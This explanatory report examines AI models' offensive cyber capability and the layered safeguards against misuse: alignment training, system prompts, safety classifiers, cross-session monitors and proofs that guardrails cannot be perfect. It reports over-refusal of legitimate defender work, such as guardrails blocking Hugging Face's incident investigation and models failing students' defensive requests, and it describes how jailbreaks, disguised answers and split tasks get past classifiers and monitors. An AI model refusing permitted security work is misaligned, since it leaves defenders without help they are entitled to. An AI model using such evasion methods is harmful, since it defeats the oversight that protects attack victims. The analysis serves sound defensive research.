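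AISLE used no harness in its first experiment and made the scanner in its second as simple as it could, although Schneier wrote in Foreign Policy that it had reproduced the Mythos results with a smaller model and "a more sophisticated harness". The two experiments show that cheap models can find some serious flaws, which is useful to an attacker but is only one part of an attack. Schneier believes that OpenAI's models had only simple harnesses when they broke into Hugging Face. If he is right, that incident is evidence that a strong model needs little extra tooling.

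### Networks that nobody is defending

Most of these scores come from simulated networks with no defenders. AISI's networks have no security staff or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. Incalmo's networks had no defenders either.

In a real company, an agent that tries hundreds of commands may trigger an alarm with any of them. Staff can then disconnect the machine or cancel the stolen password, and the agent loses its progress. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60 per cent of the time when nobody is watching, and each step carries an independent 5 per cent risk of discovery. It would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only about 19 per cent of the time, and its overall success rate would fall to about 12 per cent.

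Failed attempts also have no consequences in a simulation. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 independent attempts has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. On a real network, the first failure may alert the defenders and make the next four tries harder.

Simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones because the attack is known to be possible. Experts built The Last Ones around a chain of weaknesses that leads to the database, and the agent starts inside the network. A real attacker has to find a way in and may then discover that no such chain exists.

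The few results on defended targets are less impressive. Irregular found that Astra evaded detection in 52 per cent of attempts and Sol in 51 per cent, even though Astra was much better at almost everything else. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The ARTEMIS study used a real network, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

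AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach. Many real organisations have such networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, notes that its simulations still lacked active defenders.

### What holds attackers back now

Money is rarely the main obstacle to a single attack. A full run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and running ARTEMIS for an hour cost $18 to $59, depending on the models. But a larger budget cannot fully replace a better model. AISI found that all the models it tested made more progress with more tokens, but recent models gained the most.

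Human skill still makes a difference. People chose the targets in all these tests, and AISLE's staff had to separate real flaws from false alarms. ARTEMIS missed four flaws that human testers had found, but it found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising where to look than carrying out the attack. An experienced attacker could give it hints that a novice usually could not.

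There is good evidence that a strong model with a terminal is enough to attack weakly defended networks, provided that the attacker already has access and the terminal has ordinary hacking programs. There is much less evidence that it is enough against well-defended networks. There is also good evidence that a better harness can greatly improve the same model, but little that it lets a small model match the leading ones through a whole attack. Incalmo comes closest to doing this, but it supplied much of the skill itself and was tested on undefended networks with known flaws.

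A harness may help most when a model has the security knowledge but loses track of a long task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 in The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better harness would be more likely to fix a planning problem than a lack of skill.

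Good harnesses are also easier to get than the strongest models. The code for Incalmo, ARTEMIS and AISLE's scanner is public, and criminals already use ARTEX, which is also free. An attacker can use any of these with a stronger model and benefit from both. The companies that run the strongest models can refuse requests and close accounts, but nobody can block the use of a harness that someone has already downloaded. This makes the model the most practical place to put controls, at least until open-weight models catch up.

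A capable model may also be able to write its own harness, although the evidence is indirect. Existing harnesses are fairly small. AISLE's scanner is a single file of about 1,700 lines, and Incalmo has around 8,000. ARTEMIS already writes the instructions for its own sub-agents, but people designed the overall system. Knowing what the harness should do is probably harder than writing the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could not replace Incalmo's specialist programs, but it is far weaker than today's leading models. Those models could probably build a working harness with guidance from a skilled person, but it is unclear whether they could match ARTEMIS without that guidance. They may not need to match it, since the latest models came close to finishing AISI's 32-step attack with little more than a simple loop.

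## How do training, system prompts and classifiers try to prevent misuse?

Suppose an attacker tells an agent to get into a hospital's booking server and copy the patient list. The harness places this request after the system prompt and sends both to the company that runs the model. A safety classifier may scan them first and block the request. If the request isn't blocked, the model starts to answer, and its alignment training makes a refusal more likely. Another classifier may scan the answer as the model generates it and cut it off.

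Each of these protections can miss a harmful request or stop a harmless one. With an agent, the checks run again whenever the harness sends back the result of a command, so a longer task gives them more chances both to detect an attack and to interrupt harmless work.

### Alignment training

A model first learns to continue text of all kinds, including text about breaking into computers. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. It learns to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and people or other AI systems score them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A refusal to rob the hospital would score well, but so would a full answer to a technician who wanted to repair the same server.

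Alignment training makes small changes to a vast number of parameters, which together make the model more or less likely to refuse a particular request. It doesn't add a fixed rule, like a line in an ordinary program that rejects every request for a certain file. The model usually also chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

The strength of this tendency varies between models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used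 to produce training data, so Astra has probably learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a model had an independent 91.5 per cent chance of refusing each of ten different prompts, it would refuse all ten only about 41 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore tests its models against automated attackers that change their approach after each answer, and a model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

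Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for the failures of safety training. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and these aims conflict when someone wants help with something harmful. An attacker can get the model to favour helpfulness over safety, for instance by presenting the request as research or teaching. The claims of permission in the logs Cisco Talos collected may have worked the same way, since a model that refused everyone who claimed to be testing their own network would be of little use to security staff.

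The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers far fewer examples. It can therefore understand and answer a request in an unusual form that its safety training never taught it to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that a combination of tricks may succeed even if the model resists each one separately.

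These explanations are plausible, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the exact reasons for the failures are poorly understood. If the explanations are right, the two causes need different remedies. More varied training examples should reduce mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives are harder to fix, because the developer has to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

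### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest guardrail to change, because it is written in ordinary language and changing it requires no retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on its own website, and plans to correct the training in later models.

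A system prompt works only if the model follows it. The model reads it along with the user's messages, and alignment training has taught the model to give it priority when the two conflict. A bank could use one to restrict a model to questions about accounts, and the model would then probably decline to discuss a hospital's server. This fails if a customer gets the model to ignore the system prompt, which now rarely happens in tests. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of automated attempts to override higher-priority instructions through user messages.

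But attackers can also build their own applications. Providers sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer writes the system prompt, so an attacker can leave out every restriction and give a false purpose for the work. The system prompt and the user's messages then don't conflict, because both come from the attacker. The operators of Hephaestus used this freedom to give each of their agents a narrow job in neutral words.

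An API customer cannot remove the alignment training or switch off the provider's classifiers, because the provider controls whatever runs on its own servers. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the API refuses a flagged request unless the customer has arranged for a weaker model to answer it.

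Providers can also close accounts and keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. This lets it look for attacks that are visible only across many requests.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. A threshold can stop every attack and allow all harmless work only if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, which is unlikely in a dual-use field such as cybersecurity.

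*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system built at Anthropic. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without refusal training then wrote sample requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated, rephrased and disguised these samples so that the classifiers would learn to recognise harmful content in many forms. One classifier reads the incoming request. Another estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that estimate gets too high.

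Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming, and estimates that 183 actively took part. They spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One report had seemed to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

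However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The paper's summary presents these figures alongside the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but the red-teamers attacked the earlier prototype.

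Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material to get it past the input classifier, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This took 50 per cent more computing power, so they added a first check that needs much less. This check, called a probe, is a simple calculation on the internal signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores to decide.

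In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests and used about one-fortieth of the computing power that the single classifier needed. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to discover.

The new system clearly uses less computing, but the evidence that it is harder to jailbreak is less conclusive. Red-teamers found 13 serious flaws in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four flaws on average, but would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Most of the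 fall in refusals seems to predate the new system, since the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

Even a very accurate classifier can block more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1,000 out of ten million requests are harmful and the classifier blocks 95 per cent of them, or 950. If it also blocks 0.05 per cent of the innocent requests, that is about 5,000. If it blocks 0.38 per cent of them, that is about 38,000.

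Both papers also tested questions about weapons of mass destruction, which few people have a legitimate reason to ask in detail. Programmers and security staff send requests every day that resemble an attacker's, so a similar classifier for cybersecurity will either interrupt more legitimate work or miss more attacks.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected partners with its cybersecurity restrictions lifted. It sells Fable 5 to everyone, and guards it with a version of the probe and classifier described above. It trained the classifier on forbidden cybersecurity exchanges and on attacks written by automated red-teamers, emphasizing long agent tasks.

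In one test, agents had to write code to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. This test measured how well models write such code, so it shows little about attackers who hide what they are doing. An attacker might also finish a shorter task before the classifier reacted, although a more obviously harmful request might trigger it sooner.

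Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and describes it as much wider than in any earlier launch. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by risk, and the margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category, which includes searching for flaws that other models can already find.

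The wide margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful. Some jailbreaks only make a request look slightly safer than it is, which may be enough to unblock one of the most harmful requests if the threshold lies close to them. With a wide margin, the same jailbreak is more likely to unblock a request that was probably harmless anyway. The margin gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak, which also unblocks the most harmful requests.

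Anthropic has changed what its safeguards block several times since the launch. After a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic later narrowed the model's biology restrictions, and *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that far fewer harmless requests now trigger them. Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws.

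On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user is told about the change. The person who wanted the hospital's patient list would then face Opus 4.8's own guardrails and might still get some help. Anthropic aims to deny attackers the additional ability of Fable 5, the stronger model, rather than to prevent all assistance. It concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would, but this holds only as long as the classifiers recognise the attack.

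The hand-over also makes false alarms less disruptive, because an honest user still gets an answer from a capable model. Customers can therefore accept a wide margin more easily. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw hand-overs on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main set of tests.

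These figures are much higher than the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues reported, but they measure different things. One flagged request is enough to affect a whole session, and Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of subjects. The average also combines very different users. A security tester may run into the safeguards all day, while a novelist may never notice them.

### How OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra

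OpenAI uses similar layers for Astra, combining trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis that looks for misuse and helps disrupt it. Some of its classifiers also read the model's internal signals, as Anthropic's probe does. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on strengthening the classifiers, but for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals.

OpenAI also varies its restrictions by user. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. It also monitors these users across conversations, which could expose attackers who split a suspicious job across several sessions, as some in the Talos logs did.

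This approach spares most honest users the strictest limits, but OpenAI must first recognise which accounts are risky. An attacker with a new account or a stolen API key may look like an ordinary customer. Fable 5's margin applies to every user, so it doesn't depend on that judgement, but it affects a larger number of honest users.

OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* gives a figure comparable to Anthropic's 5 per cent, so it is hard to tell which company's approach is more disruptive.

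### Why several layers can fail together

Both companies rely on defence in depth, combining several imperfect protections so that an attacker must defeat them all. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. About 14 per cent worked against a model with alignment training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

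The same prompts succeeded only about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no refusal training, so alignment training seems to have made little difference to these results. The red-teamers had written the prompts to get past a guarded system, and had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The sample therefore shows little about how many ordinary harmful requests alignment training stops.

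It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the layers. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. In general, though, the chance that all three miss is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

An attack that gets past one layer may be much more likely than average to get past the next. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks use a disguise that always gets past all three layers, and that each layer independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, but just over 5 per cent get past all three, about fifty times the 0.1 per cent found by multiplying the three miss rates.

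There are good reasons to expect such shared failures. A false claim of permission can mislead both the model and a classifier, because both read the claim and neither can verify it. Developers may also build several classifiers from similar models and train them on the same examples, which can cause them to miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested their checks on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Scores from two classifiers of different sizes were more alike than scores from a classifier and a probe. Combining the two classifiers improved results only modestly, while combining a classifier with the probe, a different kind of check, stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone.

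Average failure rates are also misleading because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They can discard every prompt that fails and reuse one that gets past all the layers.

Developers can design layers to cover each other's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to catch requests for disguised answers, because the output classifier might not understand those answers. Disguising its answers can also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that disguised its answers. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may end up with a much weaker model, although Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that weaken it less.

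Account monitoring can catch attacks that the other layers miss because it looks at behaviour over time, as it eventually did with GTG-1002.

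## Can a model tell an attacker from a security tester?

A hospital may pay a security company to break into its booking server and show that an intruder could reach the patient list. The company's tester might give an agent the same instructions as a thief who wants to sell that list. The tester's work is legal because the hospital agreed to it, but nothing in the request proves that it agreed.

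Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than detailed questions about chemical weapons, which few people have a legitimate reason to ask. In cybersecurity, defenders have to use attackers' methods. They break into networks to find weak points, write code to prove that a flaw is serious, and take malicious software apart to see what it does.

An attacker can claim to have a testing contract just as a real tester can, and in the attackers' logs that Talos collected, models usually accepted the claim. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code instead refused to test a Wikipedia login page for someone who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, because it could not verify the claim. The researchers had made the engineer up, so the refusal was right, but a real engineer could have received the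 same answer.

### How Anthropic divides security work

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to treat each of Anthropic's four risk categories differently.

| Category | Example | Anthropic's reason | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Attackers gain far more from it than defenders, and the possible harm is severe | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code to exploit a flaw | Professionals do it every day, but it imitates a real attack | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
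| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | It tends to help defence more than attack | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Analysing logs | It improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Allow it, although the safety margin will stop some requests by mistake |

These categories describe tasks rather than people, so Anthropic largely avoids having to decide who is asking. That works well for ransomware, which hardly any defender needs to write, but less well for some other prohibited tasks. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise getting past security software, but it blocks this for everyone because attackers do it so often and the potential harm is so great.

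The problem is most obvious in the high-risk category. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse both the hospital's tester and the thief.

Searching for software flaws can be high or low risk. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to let it find the rest. It shares the long-held view in the security community that reports of flaws help defenders, who learn what to repair, more than they help attackers. But attackers can sometimes work out an attack from a published report or a repair, so Anthropic also blocks the model from automatically writing code that exploits a flaw.

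This boundary will move as competing models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. It is also hard to apply, because someone who asks a model to check a program for flaws doesn't yet know what flaws it has, and a classifier that reads the request can't easily predict how obscure they will be.

### What models refuse in tests

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues propose sorting requests by target instead. They would have agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, and always allow attacks on obvious practice targets. Everything else, which they say includes most security work, would depend on the context.

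To see how models behave now, the researchers gave eight models from American companies 29 challenges set in those four sectors. The easiest tier used bare practice servers with obvious flaws. The middle tier combined real websites with realistic flawed pages they had built and kept on their own machine. In the hardest tier, agents examined features of real websites and planned how to test them, but the researchers did not let the agents attack anything.

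Some requests in the easiest tier seemed to target a real website but were aimed at a harmless practice server. Four of the eight models always or almost always refused these. In the middle tier, six models refused at most 5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request involving the harmless targets and none involving the realistic ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its target.

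The hope was that agents would examine a target, recognise a real website and refuse. This happened in only 18 of 800 runs in the middle tier. In the hardest tier, the models identified the websites as real between 44 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but almost always went ahead anyway, perhaps partly because the task was only to write a plan.

A genuine tester could have sent the same requests and would have wanted help, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure. The tests are better evidence that the models refused the wrong requests than that they refused too few overall. All eight models are also older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

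The researchers recommend that agents investigate the target before they decide. This would help an agent tell a practice server from a power company, but it would not help the agent find out whether the company had hired the user. When the researchers later asked the models to explain their decisions, Claude Opus 4.5 apologised for helping and asked for documents proving authorisation. The researchers point out that an attacker could easily forge such documents.

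Honest users can also make things worse by explaining themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models failed to give proper help with 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague answers as well as outright refusals.

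Requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender failed 21.8 per cent of the time, against 11.6 per cent for the others. When the researchers removed these explanations from the same requests, the failure rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. The models failed most often on some of the most useful work, including 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software. They failed on none of the requests about reading logs.

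The three models in this study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, they show that a claim of permission can count against an honest user as well as help a dishonest one. A developer can train a model to trust such claims more or less, but the training can't make the claims more reliable.

### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

A model that judged every request perfectly could still help an attacker who splits the work into parts that are harmless on their own. GTG-1002 and the operators of Hephaestus both split their work this way.

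Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker can also divide the work between models. They reasoned that many harmful tasks combine a difficult, innocent part with an easy, harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong, well-guarded model and the rest to a weaker model with fewer guardrails.

In one experiment, researchers tried to get AI models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models, refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually lacked the skill. The researchers then had Claude write sound programs, which it had no reason to refuse, and had Llama add the flaws. Together the two models succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts, while neither managed much more than 3 per cent alone.

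The researchers used GPT-4 rather than human experts to judge the results, and both models are now very old. The effect may also be weaker in other security tasks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting up cybersecurity questions gave an attacker only a modest advantage over asking them directly, and less of an advantage than with biology questions. Even so, better refusal training doesn't help when no single request deserves a refusal.

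Developers can instead look for patterns across many sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) built a detector that ignores users' stated purposes. It compares what a model has given each user with experts' lists of the components of known attacks, and flags anyone who has collected enough of those components. In a test with 336 scenarios, their detector caught 75 per cent of attacks, while one that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent.

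Most of this improvement seems to come from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's method. A simpler detector, which picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72 per cent. Magnet held up better when the researchers flooded a user's history with repeated messages, but it recognises only attacks that experts have described in advance and assumes that each attacker uses only one account.

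Magnet doesn't establish who is an attacker either. Companies often hire testers to send their staff simulated phishing emails, and these testers would collect much the same components as a criminal.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for catching attackers who use several accounts. The monitor groups similar requests from different users as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews its requests together. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

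The researchers hid attacks among ordinary conversations. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, their monitor detected between 81 and 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2 to 3 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that read each conversation separately detected 75 per cent, with a similar number of false alarms. At a hundred to one, the new monitor detected 65.8 per cent and the standard one 55 per cent, both with false alarms in 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations.

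The monitor helps, but it missed about a third of attacks in the harder test. Real services probably have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues also expect that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise each part of an attack can still get some of the work done.

### Why most flags are wrong

A provider can trust a classifier's flags less when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of the 1,000,000 security sessions in a month are malicious, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

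It catches 950 malicious sessions and misses 50. It also flags 2 per cent of the 999,000 legitimate sessions, which is 19,980. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

950 ÷ (950 + 19,980) ≈ 0.045,

or about 1 in 22. The classifier is right about 98 per cent of all sessions, but if it flags one, the user is probably innocent.

Catching more attacks would hardly change this. If the classifier caught all 1,000, about 1 flag in 21 would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.095 per cent of legitimate sessions, about one-twentieth of the original rate. That would be hard to achieve because legitimate and malicious requests often look the same.

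If a tester runs 100 sessions a month, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, the tester would have about an 87 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that month. In practice the risk would vary, and a tester whose normal work resembles an attack might be stopped far more often.

Closing an account over one flag makes little sense if 21 out of 22 flags are wrong. It may be reasonable to pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or to have someone look at the account's other activity. But in this example, reviewers would have to check almost 21,000 sessions each month, and they would be just as unsure whether the user had permission.

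Information about users can improve the accuracy of flags more than a better reading of their requests can. Suppose the provider applies the same classifier to 1,000 sessions from accounts that already look suspicious, and 100 of these sessions are malicious. The classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, so about 84 per cent of its flags are correct. The flags are more reliable because attacks are more common in this group, although the classifier itself is unchanged.

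### When guardrails stop the defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's test models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder had left a record of more than 17,000 events, and that the company wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and code.

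Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped the team finish work in hours that would usually take days. Running it locally also meant that the records, which contained stolen login details, didn't leave the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

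Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Schneier writes in Foreign Policy that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were unavailable. If Fable was among the models that refused, its safeguards blocked work that Anthropic classes as benign, a category that includes log analysis and responding to break-ins.

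Guardrails can stop a company from investigating a cyberattack, even though attackers often get past them. An attacker can describe the work in neutral words and try again after a refusal, while an investigator has to submit the evidence as it is, full of attack commands. A guardrail that looks for dangerous material may therefore be more likely to block the investigation than the attack.

Cisco's Talos researchers call this burden on defenders the "safety penalty". They argue that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand when minutes may matter, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. They advise organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready.

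An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which gives it full control but requires money and expertise that most security teams lack. It can also rent dedicated machines from a provider that adds no guardrails, but such machines are often in short supply. Talos describes a cheaper arrangement in which a commercial model handles most requests, and when it refuses one, software passes the request to a smaller model that the organisation controls. Talos's most speculative proposal is for companies in the same industry to pay for a shared model and agree on the rules for its use.

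Talos does not say how often current models refuse legitimate security work, so it is hard to tell how much refusals hinder defenders. It writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. Switching was also unusually easy for Hugging Face, because hosting models is its business. A small company in the same position might have had no alternative.

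The incident shows that guardrails can obstruct a defender, but it is weaker evidence that they give attackers an advantage. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it, and suggested that it might be a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack came from OpenAI's own models, whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off for a test, so it does not show that a criminal benefited from a freely available model.

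Schneier, who wants defenders to have the strongest models, complains that Fable 5 would not even edit his essay on the subject. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models (carried by CNA as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*). Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, said in the same report that companies should change who gets access rather than remove the safeguards. Hugging Face also stressed that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

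### The developers' reply

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives verified users abilities it withholds from others. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models when the two companies' security teams made contact. This access could help Hugging Face improve its defences, but it came too late for the first stage of the response.

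Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. It has written elsewhere that it would prefer to allow many of the requests in Fable 5's safety margin. It also says it expects to block high-risk work only until it can better ensure that the people with access are legitimate users.

Both companies are therefore looking for evidence outside the request, such as a verified identity or a known employer. Such evidence is more reliable than a claim that anyone can type, although a verified tester can still misuse the access and a thief can steal the account. Relying on it also favours organisations that have applied in advance, because a company that first contacts a provider during a break-in will face the ordinary guardrails until someone approves its request.

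## Is there a proof that every model can be jailbroken?

No proof covers every possible model. Researchers have proved that several kinds of guardrail cannot be perfect, but each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the guardrail or the attacker. Some of these proofs show that a guardrail must make mistakes, but not how an attacker could find them.

### A model as a mixture of behaviours

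Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, come closest to a general result. They consider a model with alignment training but no classifiers, and describe its text as a mixture from two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved. These are not separate parts of the program. A model learns from text by both polite and abusive people, for instance, and can continue either kind. In symbols,

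P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the bad and good sources, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Alignment training makes α small.

A prompt changes these weights. If its text is more typical of the bad source, the model gives that source more weight when it continues. By Bayes' rule,

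new odds of the bad source = old odds × P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt).

Suppose α is 0.1 per cent, so the odds are 1 to 999, and each sentence of the prompt is four times as likely under the bad source as under the good one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad source | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 to 999 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 256 to 999 | 20.4% |
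| 5 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |

After ten sentences, the bad source's weight is about 99.9 per cent. Even if better training made that source a thousand times rarer, so that its weight started at one in a million, ten sentences would still raise the weight above 50 per cent.

For the general theorem, Wolf and colleagues score each sentence's behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

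- α is greater than zero.
- The bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. Each new sentence from the bad source is likelier under that source than under the good one, by an average log ratio of more than β. In the example above, the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39.

Then for any ε above zero, however small, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than

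(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

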